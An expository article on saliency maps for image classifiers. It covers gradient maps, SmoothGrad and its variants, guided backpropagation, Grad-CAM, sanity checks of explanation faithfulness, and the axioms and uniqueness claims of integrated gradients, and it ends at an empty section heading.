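# Saliency Maps, Their Sanity Checks and Concept Activation Vectors: Google Brain's Work on Testing Explanations of Image Classifiers

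## Explaining an image classifier, and why the explanation needs checking

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks, which compute their answers through millions of multiplications and additions. A person cannot learn why the answer was "zebra" by reading through that arithmetic. A saliency map is a common attempt at an explanation. It assigns each pixel in the image a number for its importance to the classifier's output, and usually appears as a heatmap.

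From 2017 to about 2020, researchers at Google devised explanation methods and tested whether such explanations depend on the model at all. Most of them belonged to Google Brain, a research team that has since merged with DeepMind (Google DeepMind, 2023). The Google Brain researchers included Been Kim, Martin Wattenberg, Fernanda Viégas, Daniel Smilkov, Pieter-Jan Kindermans, Sara Hooker, Julius Adebayo, Justin Gilmer and Ian Goodfellow. Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan worked elsewhere in Google, and Moritz Hardt, who helped develop the randomization tests, was at the University of California, Berkeley.

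Three of the methods date from 2017. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a reference image and the actual one, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues averaged the maps of many noisy copies of one image. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues replaced pixels with concepts that a person chooses, such as stripes.

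Researchers began to doubt saliency maps almost immediately. *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) showed that some maps change under a shift of the input that doesn't affect the model's predictions. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some maps hardly change when random numbers replace the model's weights. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much accuracy a network loses when it is trained without the pixels that a map ranks highest.

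### From pixels to logits

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. A color picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers. Call the list $x$ and its length $d$. The classifier is then a function $S: \mathbb{R}^d \to \mathbb{R}^C$ that turns $d$ numbers into $C$ scores, one for each class. The raw score of class $c$, written $S_c(x)$, is the logit of that class, and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest logit:

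$$\text{class}(x) = \operatorname{argmax}_{c}\, S_c(x)$$

A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, without changing their ranking. Many experiments in this field use ImageNet, a collection of web photographs. Its most common version has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023).

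The function $S$ is a chain of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum on. Training adjusts the weights using many labeled images until the correct class tends to get the highest score. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a particular image, so it differs from image to image even though the weights stay fixed after training.

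Most of these networks apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU) to each sum before passing it on. The ReLU is the function $\max(z, 0)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function like this between them, a stack of layers would only compute a weighted sum of its inputs.

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. One grid might respond to vertical edges wherever they occur. Its outputs form a new grid called a feature map. A convolutional layer uses many grids of weights and produces a feature map for each. Later layers apply convolutions to the feature maps of earlier ones, and the maps get smaller. In VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network, the feature maps of the last convolutional layer measure 14 by 14.

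The gradient collects the derivatives of one number with respect to many others. For a logit and the pixels, each derivative $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$ is the rate at which the score of class $c$ would rise if pixel value $i$ increased slightly and everything else stayed the same. Backpropagation computes all these derivatives in one backward pass through the network, from the logit to the pixels. Adebayo and colleagues give the simplest example, the linear function $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Its gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, which is exactly the function's weights and is the same for every input. In a deep network, the gradient differs from image to image and describes only how the score responds to very small changes to that image.

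### What people want from a saliency map

The simplest saliency map is the gradient of a logit, laid out in the shape of the image. Other methods alter the backward pass, average over several inputs or multiply the result by the image. All of them aim to find the parts of the image that most influenced the classification.

One use of these explanations is debugging. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target, and noticed that several atoms in the same molecule received identical scores although they had different neighbors. The scores hinted at a flaw in the architecture, and inspecting the network confirmed that it did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs.

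Another use is finding bias. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on the top 250 pictures for each word from an image search engine. It reached 82% accuracy on test images, and the maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, a retrained network scored 90% on a more balanced test set. This fits the maps' focus on faces and hairstyles, though a more balanced training set might well have helped whatever the maps had highlighted.

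In the best-known example, a classifier learned to recognize horses by a watermark and failed once researchers removed it, according to *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020). About a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC, a standard image collection, had this watermark in the lower left corner. Accuracy on the usual test images could not expose the fault, because those images contained the same watermarks. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), named this kind of fault after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its master's cues. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the same classifier recognized boats by the water and trains by the rails, and that the organizers and participants of the PASCAL challenge had overlooked the watermarks for years.

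In medical review, a doctor also wants to see what in a scan led to a diagnosis. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports an experiment in which three radiologists judged 912 CT images of lungs, first without heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and their reading time fell by about a quarter. Because the heatmaps always came second, some of the gain may be due to seeing the same scans again.

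### Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Two methods from outside Google appear in many of the later tests. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, working at the University of Freiburg, introduced guided backpropagation, which changes one rule of the backward pass. Let $f^l$ be the number that enters a ReLU on the way forward, and $R^{l+1}$ the derivative that arrives at the same ReLU on the way back. Ordinary backpropagation lets the derivative through if the forward number was positive and otherwise replaces it with zero:

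$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[f^{l} > 0]\; R^{l+1}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it does not. Guided backpropagation adds a second condition, that the derivative itself be positive:

$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[f^{l} > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\; R^{l+1}$$

If the forward number is 2 and the returning derivative is −3, the ordinary rule passes −3 on toward the pixels and the guided rule passes 0. This change removes the influence of units that lower the score, and Springenberg and colleagues reported that it yields much sharper pictures. They also note that the result is no longer the true gradient of anything the network computes.

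Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues developed at Virginia Tech and Georgia Tech, stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map of that layer and $A^k_{ij}$ its value at position $(i, j)$. The method first gives each feature map a weight for class $c$, the average of the logit's derivatives over all $Z$ positions of the map:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

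It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

In VGG-16, the Grad-CAM map has 14 by 14 cells, which software enlarges to the size of the image, so each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels. The map is coarse, but it differs from class to class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for both classes, while Grad-CAM highlights the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer". Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the two maps pixel by pixel to produce one that is both detailed and specific to the class.

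Grad-CAM requires no change to the network, and *Segmentation-Free 3D Deep Learning for CT-Based Chronic Rhinosinusitis Classification* describes it as one of the most widely used explanation methods in medical imaging.

### The missing ground truth

A saliency map can't be checked against a more accurate reference, as a thermometer can, because nobody knows the true importance of a pixel to a large network. Kindermans and colleagues note that ground truth would require full transparency into how the model reaches its decision, which is what the map is supposed to provide. Hooker and colleagues likewise point out that anyone who knew what mattered to the model would not need to estimate it.

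A strange map therefore has at least two possible causes. Gradient maps often look like scattered specks, with bright pixels far from the object. Smilkov and colleagues say the specks may be accurate, since the network might depend on pixels that look random to a person. The specks may also be an artifact of using the derivative to measure importance.

The same ambiguity arises in medicine. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps of a network that classifies three-dimensional scans. Only 37 marked a slice that contained the lesion, and none marked the lesion's core. The ratings alone don't show whether the network was using something other than the lesion or Grad-CAM failed to show what the network was using.

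Sundararajan and colleagues looked for an experiment that would separate the two causes but did not find one. They considered altering the highest-ranked pixels and measuring how far the score drops, but the score may drop merely because the altered images look unnatural and the network has never seen anything like them. They also considered measuring how much of the map falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object, but the context outside the box can be real evidence. For a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, their own map also highlighted the leaf. They turned instead to axioms, which are properties that any acceptable method should have, and derived integrated gradients from them.

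Selvaraju and colleagues were more willing to rely on experiment. In each of 2,510 images, they covered one patch at a time, recorded how the score changed, and compared the changes with the saliency maps. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They concluded that Grad-CAM is more faithful. They may be right, but 0.254 is a weak correlation, and an image with a covered patch is an unnatural input.

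Axioms have not settled the matter either. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The survey argues that the question of which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, because each method builds in its own assumptions about what importance means. That is a fair point about methods that respond to the model in different ways, but a map that does not respond to the model at all still fails to explain it.

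### Plausible and faithful explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. They wrote about language software, but the distinction applies equally well to image classifiers. They suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

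Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model when punctuation was highlighted and would make better decisions, although every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on.

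Adebayo and colleagues compared several saliency maps with the output of an edge detector on the same photographs and found a striking resemblance. An edge detector is an image-processing routine that marks sharp transitions between light and dark. It uses no training and no classifier, so its output cannot explain a classifier's answer. Yet an outline of a bird looks like a good reason for the answer "bird", and a viewer can easily mistake it for one.

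Some medical researchers now draw this distinction carefully. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, experts reported more trust in 86.7% of evaluations after seeing the Grad-CAM maps, and in 74.7% of cases the highlighted regions agreed strongly with those the experts had picked. The study treats these figures only as evidence of plausibility.

### What a test can establish

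Even without ground truth, researchers can test for things that a faithful explanation must do. Adebayo and colleagues consider which changes leave a method's output the same. A map must depend on the model's weights to be useful for debugging the model. If the map stays the same after the weights change completely, the method is useless for debugging, whatever the true importance of each pixel.

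Passing such a test proves much less than failing it. A method that scrambled the network's weights into a pattern of random dots would produce maps that changed whenever the weights did, but those maps would explain nothing. Jacovi and Goldberg note a similar imbalance in testing whether a method gives similar explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. A few counterexamples refute a method, but proving that it meets the requirement would take a very large number of cases, perhaps every possible input. Adebayo and colleagues therefore present their work as a step toward stricter evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

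A failed test should also be interpreted carefully. Any explanation short of the full model leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined search will find a counterexample to every method. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. Researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, since the available tests are indirect and rest on different assumptions.

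## Gradient maps and SmoothGrad

To compute a gradient map, a program runs the image through the network, picks a class (usually the winning one) and backpropagates from that class's logit to the pixels. The result is

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

Software then combines the red, green and blue derivatives at each pixel into one number and draws a heatmap.

A large value means that a tiny change to the pixel would change the score a lot, but the pixel may not have contributed much to the score. Smilkov and colleagues note that an important feature may "saturate" the score. For example, if a zebra's stripes have already raised the logit as high as stripes can, slightly stronger stripes add nothing, so the gradient there is close to zero.

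### Why the maps look noisy

The gradient map of a gazelle photograph is a scatter of specks that only roughly follows the animal. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivative changes too sharply with small changes to the image to mean much at any single image. They added a little Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 0.01) to a photograph and computed derivatives along a straight line from the original to the noisy copy. A person cannot tell the two ends apart, and the network classified every image along the line correctly. Yet the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of one pixel swung sharply, even relative to the largest derivative in the image. The plot covers only that pixel, so it doesn't show how common such swings are.

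ReLUs make the swings likely. Each ReLU has a corner at zero, so the network's score consists of many linear pieces that meet at creases. The gradient is constant within a piece and jumps at a crease, and ordinary training does nothing to keep the gradients of neighboring pieces similar. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), which applies saliency maps to weather forecasting, calls this the shattered gradients problem.

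### Averaging over noisy copies

If the gradient at one image is unreliable, the average gradient over many similar images may be more informative. Nobody can compute that average exactly in a space with 150,528 dimensions, so SmoothGrad estimates it from random samples:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{M_c(x + \epsilon_1) + \dots + M_c(x + \epsilon_n)}{n}, \qquad \text{each } \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

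SmoothGrad makes $n$ copies of the image, adds fresh noise to every pixel value of each copy, computes a gradient map of each for the same class, and averages the maps. It can also use another method in place of $M_c$. Smilkov and colleagues found that averaging made the maps of integrated gradients and guided backpropagation more coherent too. However, if the underlying method fails under input shifts, SmoothGrad does as well.

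The noise level is $\sigma$ divided by the range of pixel values in the image. On Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, noise of 10% to 20% gave the best balance between a clean map and keeping the structure of the image, although the best level varied between images. For pixel values from 0 to 255, 10% noise has a standard deviation of 25.5, which is plainly visible as grain. Using more than 50 samples changed the maps little. Training the network on noisy images also sharpened its maps, and combining this training with SmoothGrad gave the most coherent ones.

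A function of one variable shows how the averaging works. Let the "image" be a single number $x$, with the score

$$S(x) = x^2 + 0.02\sin(100x)$$

This is a smooth trend plus a rapid wiggle that never moves the score by more than 0.02. The derivative is

$$S'(x) = 2x + 2\cos(100x)$$

Differentiation has multiplied the wiggle's amplitude by 100, so the wiggle now obscures the trend. The derivative falls from 2.93 at $x = 0.50$ to −0.78 at $x = 0.53$, although the score rises only from 0.24 to 0.29.

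SmoothGrad adds noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ to $x$ and averages the derivatives. The trend stays at $2x$ because positive and negative noise cancel. The cosine goes up and down several times within the range of the noise, so averaging multiplies it by $e^{-(100\sigma)^2/2} = e^{-12.5}$, or about 0.000004. The averaged derivative is 1.00 at the first point and 1.06 at the second. With 50 random samples the estimate would typically be off by about 0.2, and halving that error would take 200 samples, so each additional sample helps less. If the noise is too weak, most of the wiggle remains, because at $\sigma = 0.005$ the factor is 0.88.

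### Display choices and what they hide

The same array of derivatives can produce very different pictures, depending partly on whether their signs are kept. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the digits are always white on black, so a positive derivative means that more ink at that pixel would support the class. In photographs, the sign depends on the background. A bright ball on a dark background tends to have positive derivatives, and a dark ball on a bright background tends to have negative ones. Smilkov and colleagues therefore got clearer pictures from ImageNet by taking absolute values, but these pictures no longer show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. PAIR's *Saliency methods for TensorFlow*, software from Google's People + AI Research group, offers a grayscale display for when the sign does not matter and a two-sided one for when it does.

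A few pixels usually have far larger derivatives than the rest. On an uncapped color scale, these pixels would make the rest of the map look almost entirely black, so Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile. In a map of 224 by 224 pixels, the top 500 or so then look equally bright, even if one has a derivative many times larger than the others.

A better reason than appearance for multiplying the map by the image is that, in a linear model $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$, the product $w_i x_i$ is exactly what input $i$ adds to the output. But the product also copies the image's own edges into the map, and it makes the map zero wherever the pixel value is zero. If black is zero, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, compared integrated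 gradients with and without this multiplication and concluded that it made the maps look better but perform worse in tests that insert or delete pixels.

### Judging the maps by eye

Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth, so they judged the maps by eye. To assess coherence, they checked whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background in a random sample of 200 images. SmoothGrad's maps were consistently more coherent than those from the plain gradient or integrated gradients, especially when the object stood against a uniform background. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but often failed on images with uniform backgrounds.

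They also looked at images with two recognizable objects, such as a cat and a dog. They computed a map for each class, scaled both to run from 0 to 1, subtracted one from the other and colored the difference from blue to red. A method that distinguishes the two classes well should turn one animal red and the other blue. SmoothGrad did this best and guided backpropagation worst.

These are the developers' impressions of their own method, without scores or independent raters. Coherence also tests whether a map looks plausible rather than whether it is faithful, because the network can use the background as real evidence. The two-object comparison is more informative, because a faithful map should normally differ between classes. The sharpest maps were the worst at distinguishing the classes, which is a good reason not to treat sharpness as evidence of faithfulness.

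### SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad

Two variants use the same noisy copies but combine the maps differently. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each derivative before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the derivatives:

$$\text{SG}^2_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x+\epsilon_k)^2, \qquad \text{Var}_c(x) = \text{SG}^2_c(x) - \hat{M}_c(x)^2$$

At each pixel, SmoothGrad-Squared equals the VarGrad value plus the square of the SmoothGrad value. In the one-variable example, at $x = 0.5$ with $\sigma = 0.05$, SmoothGrad is 1.00, VarGrad is 2.01 and SmoothGrad-Squared is 3.01. Squaring stops positive and negative swings from canceling, so the wiggle that SmoothGrad removes makes up about two thirds of the squared result.

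The name "SmoothGrad" on a map may be misleading. Hooker and colleagues report that SmoothGrad-Squared is not in the original paper but is the default in the code released with it. PAIR's current library defaults to 15% noise, 25 copies and a "magnitude" setting that squares the gradients. MONAI, a medical imaging library, has the same defaults. Anyone who receives a "SmoothGrad" map has good reason to ask whether the software squared the gradients, especially since Hooker and colleagues found that both variants did far better than plain SmoothGrad in their pixel-removal tests.

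### What noise averaging measures

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, set out to replace the random noise with a formula. They expanded the gradient at a noisy copy as a Taylor series, which writes a function near a point in terms of its derivatives at that point. With one variable and many samples, the odd powers of the noise average to zero, and what remains is

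$$\hat{M}(x) \approx M(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}M''(x) + \frac{\sigma^4}{8}M''''(x) + \dots$$

SmoothGrad is then the ordinary gradient plus a series of higher derivatives. Seo and colleagues saw no term in the series that corresponds to smoothing, so they concluded that SmoothGrad "does not make the gradient of the score function smooth".

The series is right for smooth functions, but the conclusion does not follow. In the one-variable example, each pair of derivatives multiplies the cosine by $-100^2$, so the series turns $2\cos(100x)$ into

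$$2\cos(100x)\left(1 - \frac{(100\sigma)^2}{2} + \frac{(100\sigma)^4}{8} - \dots\right) = 2\cos(100x)\,e^{-(100\sigma)^2/2}$$

The higher derivatives in the series cancel the gradient's rapid fluctuations. But a ReLU network's higher derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so the series, taken literally, would make SmoothGrad identical to the plain gradient. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are only piecewise differentiable, and reply that a network can closely approximate a smooth function.

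Sarpong and Commey later showed, without using the series, that under mild conditions the expected SmoothGrad map is exactly the gradient of a smoothed model, whose score at $x$ is the original model's average score over noisy copies of $x$. This holds only if the program averages signed derivatives. If it takes absolute values first, the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

Seo and colleagues' other finding, that VarGrad is independent of the gradient, holds up better. Adding $5x$ to the score in the example raises the derivative by 5 everywhere but leaves the variance at 2.01. VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies across the noisy copies, and Sarpong and Commey also describe it as marking features whose gradient is unstable. A pixel with a large but steady influence on the score would have a VarGrad value near zero.

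Another description needs no derivatives at all. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that with unlimited samples SmoothGrad gives the slopes of the linear function that best fits the model's outputs on the noisy copies. For input $i$ the slope is

$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}\big(a_i,\, f(a)\big)}{\sigma^2}$$

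where $a$ is a noisy copy, $a_i$ its $i$-th value and $f(a)$ the model's output. They also proved that the map cannot change faster than a limit proportional to $1/\sigma$ as the input changes, so stronger noise guarantees steadier maps. But a steady map is not necessarily a faithful one. The fitted slopes describe the model's behavior on grainy pictures, which it may never have met in training.

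The noise level thus helps determine what the map shows. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour analyze this in terms of frequency, meaning how rapidly the score fluctuates as pixel values change. Taking the gradient amplifies high frequencies and adding noise suppresses them, so the map mostly reflects a band in between, which depends on $\sigma$. Their SmoothGrad-Squared maps of the same photographs on ResNet-50, another common ImageNet network, looked very different at different noise levels. Someone who adjusts $\sigma$ until the map looks right may therefore be choosing the answer they expected. One remedy Mehrpanah and colleagues propose is to average over many noise levels.

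### Whether the noise is an artifact

Smilkov and colleagues did not settle whether the specks are an artifact. They called their explanation a conjecture and suggested that SmoothGrad might work for other reasons, such as noise affecting some textures differently from others. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes the question as unsettled.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) tried to answer this question in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and pasted the same 10 by 10 patch of random pixels into the upper left corner of every training image before training a network on them. The patch could not help the network tell the classes apart, and test accuracy barely changed. Both the gradient maps and the SmoothGrad maps still had nonzero values on the patch. The researchers concluded that gradient maps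 can be untruthful, but did not claim that all the noise is irrelevant.

Their experiment shows that a pixel can be bright in the saliency map without being useful for the task. The gradient may still describe the network accurately. The patch never varied during training, so training did not penalize the network for responding to changes in it, and altering the patch might really have changed the score.

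Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, attribute the graininess to the network itself. They trained networks that were identical except that some used a ReLU with its sharp corner rounded off. They measured the graininess of the gradient maps by their average spatial frequency, where a higher number means finer grain. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the average was 0.390 with ordinary ReLUs and 0.202 with rounded ones. SmoothGrad lowered the first figure to 0.286 but hardly changed the second. Mehrpanah and colleagues call this reduction an "explanation gap", because the smoothed map no longer describes the original network. On ResNet-50, the gap was 0.017 for SmoothGrad and 0.130 for Grad-CAM. The measure is only a proxy, since two maps can highlight different places and still be equally grainy.

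These results suggest that the specks aren't merely an error of the method, but they don't show that the specks matter to the classification. In the one-variable example, the raw derivative correctly reflects a real wiggle in the function, but that wiggle never moves the score by more than 0.02. The raw gradient measures the effect of tiny changes to the image, while SmoothGrad measures the average trend over changes about as large as the noise.

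## Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated gradients compares an image with a baseline instead of making small changes to the image. The baseline is a reference input, such as an all-black picture, that represents the absence of information. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that people assign blame in much the same way, by imagining a cause absent and asking how the outcome would differ. Their method takes the difference between the model's outputs for the image and the baseline and divides it among the input features. It satisfies all the axioms below.

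### The axioms

Sensitivity (a) requires a nonzero attribution for a feature if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and the model gives them different outputs. Sensitivity (b) requires an attribution of zero for any feature that the model's output never depends on.

The plain gradient violates Sensitivity (a). Take the one-variable network

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

with the baseline $x = 0$ and the input $x = 2$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. Only $x$ can have caused the rise, yet the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help, because 2 times 0 is still 0. Guided backpropagation fails for the same reason, since it lets nothing through a ReLU that is off at the input.

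Implementation Invariance requires equal attributions for any two networks that give the same output for every input, however differently their layers compute it. Gradients satisfy this axiom. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass the score back through the layers by rules of their own, do not. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two small networks:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

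The two networks give the same output for every input, and both output 1 at $(3, 1)$. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, DeepLIFT assigns 1.5 and −0.5 to the two features in one network, but 2 and −1 in the other. Integrated gradients assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in both. Training could produce either set of weights by chance, so an explanation of the function should not depend on which one it produced.

Linearity requires that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions be the same weighted sum of theirs. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. Symmetry preservation requires two features to receive equal attributions if swapping them never changes the model's output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline.

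### Adding up gradients along a line

Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the image $x$. With a black baseline, this amounts to gradually turning up the brightness of the photograph. At each point on the line the method computes the gradient of the output $F$. It then averages these gradients and multiplies the average for each pixel by the distance that the pixel has moved:

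$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-variable example, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half. Multiplying the average derivative, 1/2, by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the output.

A program replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ steps:

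$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

With 5 steps the example gives 0.8, and with 25 steps it gives 0.96. Completeness lets a user detect such an error without knowing the right attributions. The user adds up the attributions, compares the total with $F(x) - F(x')$, and increases $m$ if the two differ too much. Sundararajan and colleagues usually came within 5% using 20 to 300 steps, each requiring one gradient computation. A highly nonlinear translation network took 100 to 1,000 steps.

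The check tests only the arithmetic. Errors in individual pixels' attributions can cancel in the total, and the total is correct for any baseline, including a badly chosen one.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) plots the output of Inception V4, an ImageNet network, along the line from a baseline to a photograph. The output for the correct class rose steeply near the baseline and then hardly changed. The plain gradient fails under this kind of saturation. Integrated gradients avoids the problem by including the steep part, but most of the attribution then comes from images much closer to the baseline than to the photograph.

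### Sharing credit between features

The axioms do not determine how to share credit when features act together. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with the baseline $(0, 0)$ and the input $(1, 3)$. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, $x_1$ is the smaller of the two, so the gradient is $(1, 0)$. Integrated gradients therefore attributes the whole output of 1 to $x_1$ and none of it to $x_2$.

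The Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from game theory, switches the features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time and averages each feature's credit over every order. If $x_1$ switches first, the minimum stays at 0 until $x_2$ switches, so $x_2$ gets all the credit. In the other order, $x_1$ gets it, so each feature's average credit is 1/2.

Both answers are defensible. The output follows $x_1$ along the whole line, but it would have stayed at 0 if $x_2$ had. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". Their objections to Shapley–Shubik are practical. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and therefore 10,000! orders, and each order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Many of the images with only some pixels switched would also look unlike anything the network saw in training.

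### The uniqueness claims and their corrections

A path method adds up gradients along a chosen route from the baseline to the input, and integrated gradients is the path method that uses a straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy Implementation Invariance, Sensitivity (b), Linearity and Completeness, and that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. If both claims were true, anyone who accepted the axioms would have little choice but to use integrated gradients, but neither claim is true as stated.

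The claim about path methods came from a theorem in the economics of cost sharing, in which several parties split the cost of a joint project. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that higher demand never lowers the cost there, and nobody pays a negative share. A classifier's score can fall when a pixel gets brighter, so attributions can be negative and the theorem does not apply to classifiers.

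If attributions can be negative, the axioms allow paths that double back. For the score $x_1x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, a path could first go once around the unit square, through $(0,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$ back to $(0,0)$, and then straight to $(1,1)$. The loop contributes 1 to $x_1$ and −1 to $x_2$, and the straight part adds 1/2 to each. The totals, 1.5 and −0.5, add up to 1 as completeness requires, but $x_2$ gets negative credit even though raising it never lowers the score.

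Lundstrom and colleagues rule out such results with an additional axiom, which requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as features move from the baseline toward the input. They prove that the remaining methods are exactly those that average attributions over paths on which no feature reverses direction. This class includes both integrated gradients and Shapley–Shubik.

Lerma and Lucas (2021) refuted the symmetry claim in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*. Symmetry preservation constrains the path only when two features equal each other at both the baseline and the input. Lerma and Lucas constructed a path that is straight in that case and curved otherwise. They admit that it is artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines.

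They also found a gap in the proof of completeness, which assumed only that the function is continuous and has a derivative almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase meets both conditions, but it climbs from 0 to 1 with a derivative of 0 almost everywhere, so adding up its gradients gives 0 rather than 1. The repaired proof requires a limit on how fast the function can change, which common networks satisfy. It also requires a derivative at almost every point of the path itself. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ fails this requirement on the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, where it has no gradient at any point.

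Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, later proved several corrected versions of the uniqueness claim. In one of them, integrated gradients is the only method that uses a single path along which no feature reverses direction, preserves symmetry and gives the same attributions when a feature changes units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. They still doubt that there is a single best attribution method. The corrections do not change the map a program computes, but they weaken the argument for choosing integrated gradients over other methods.

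### Pixels that match the baseline

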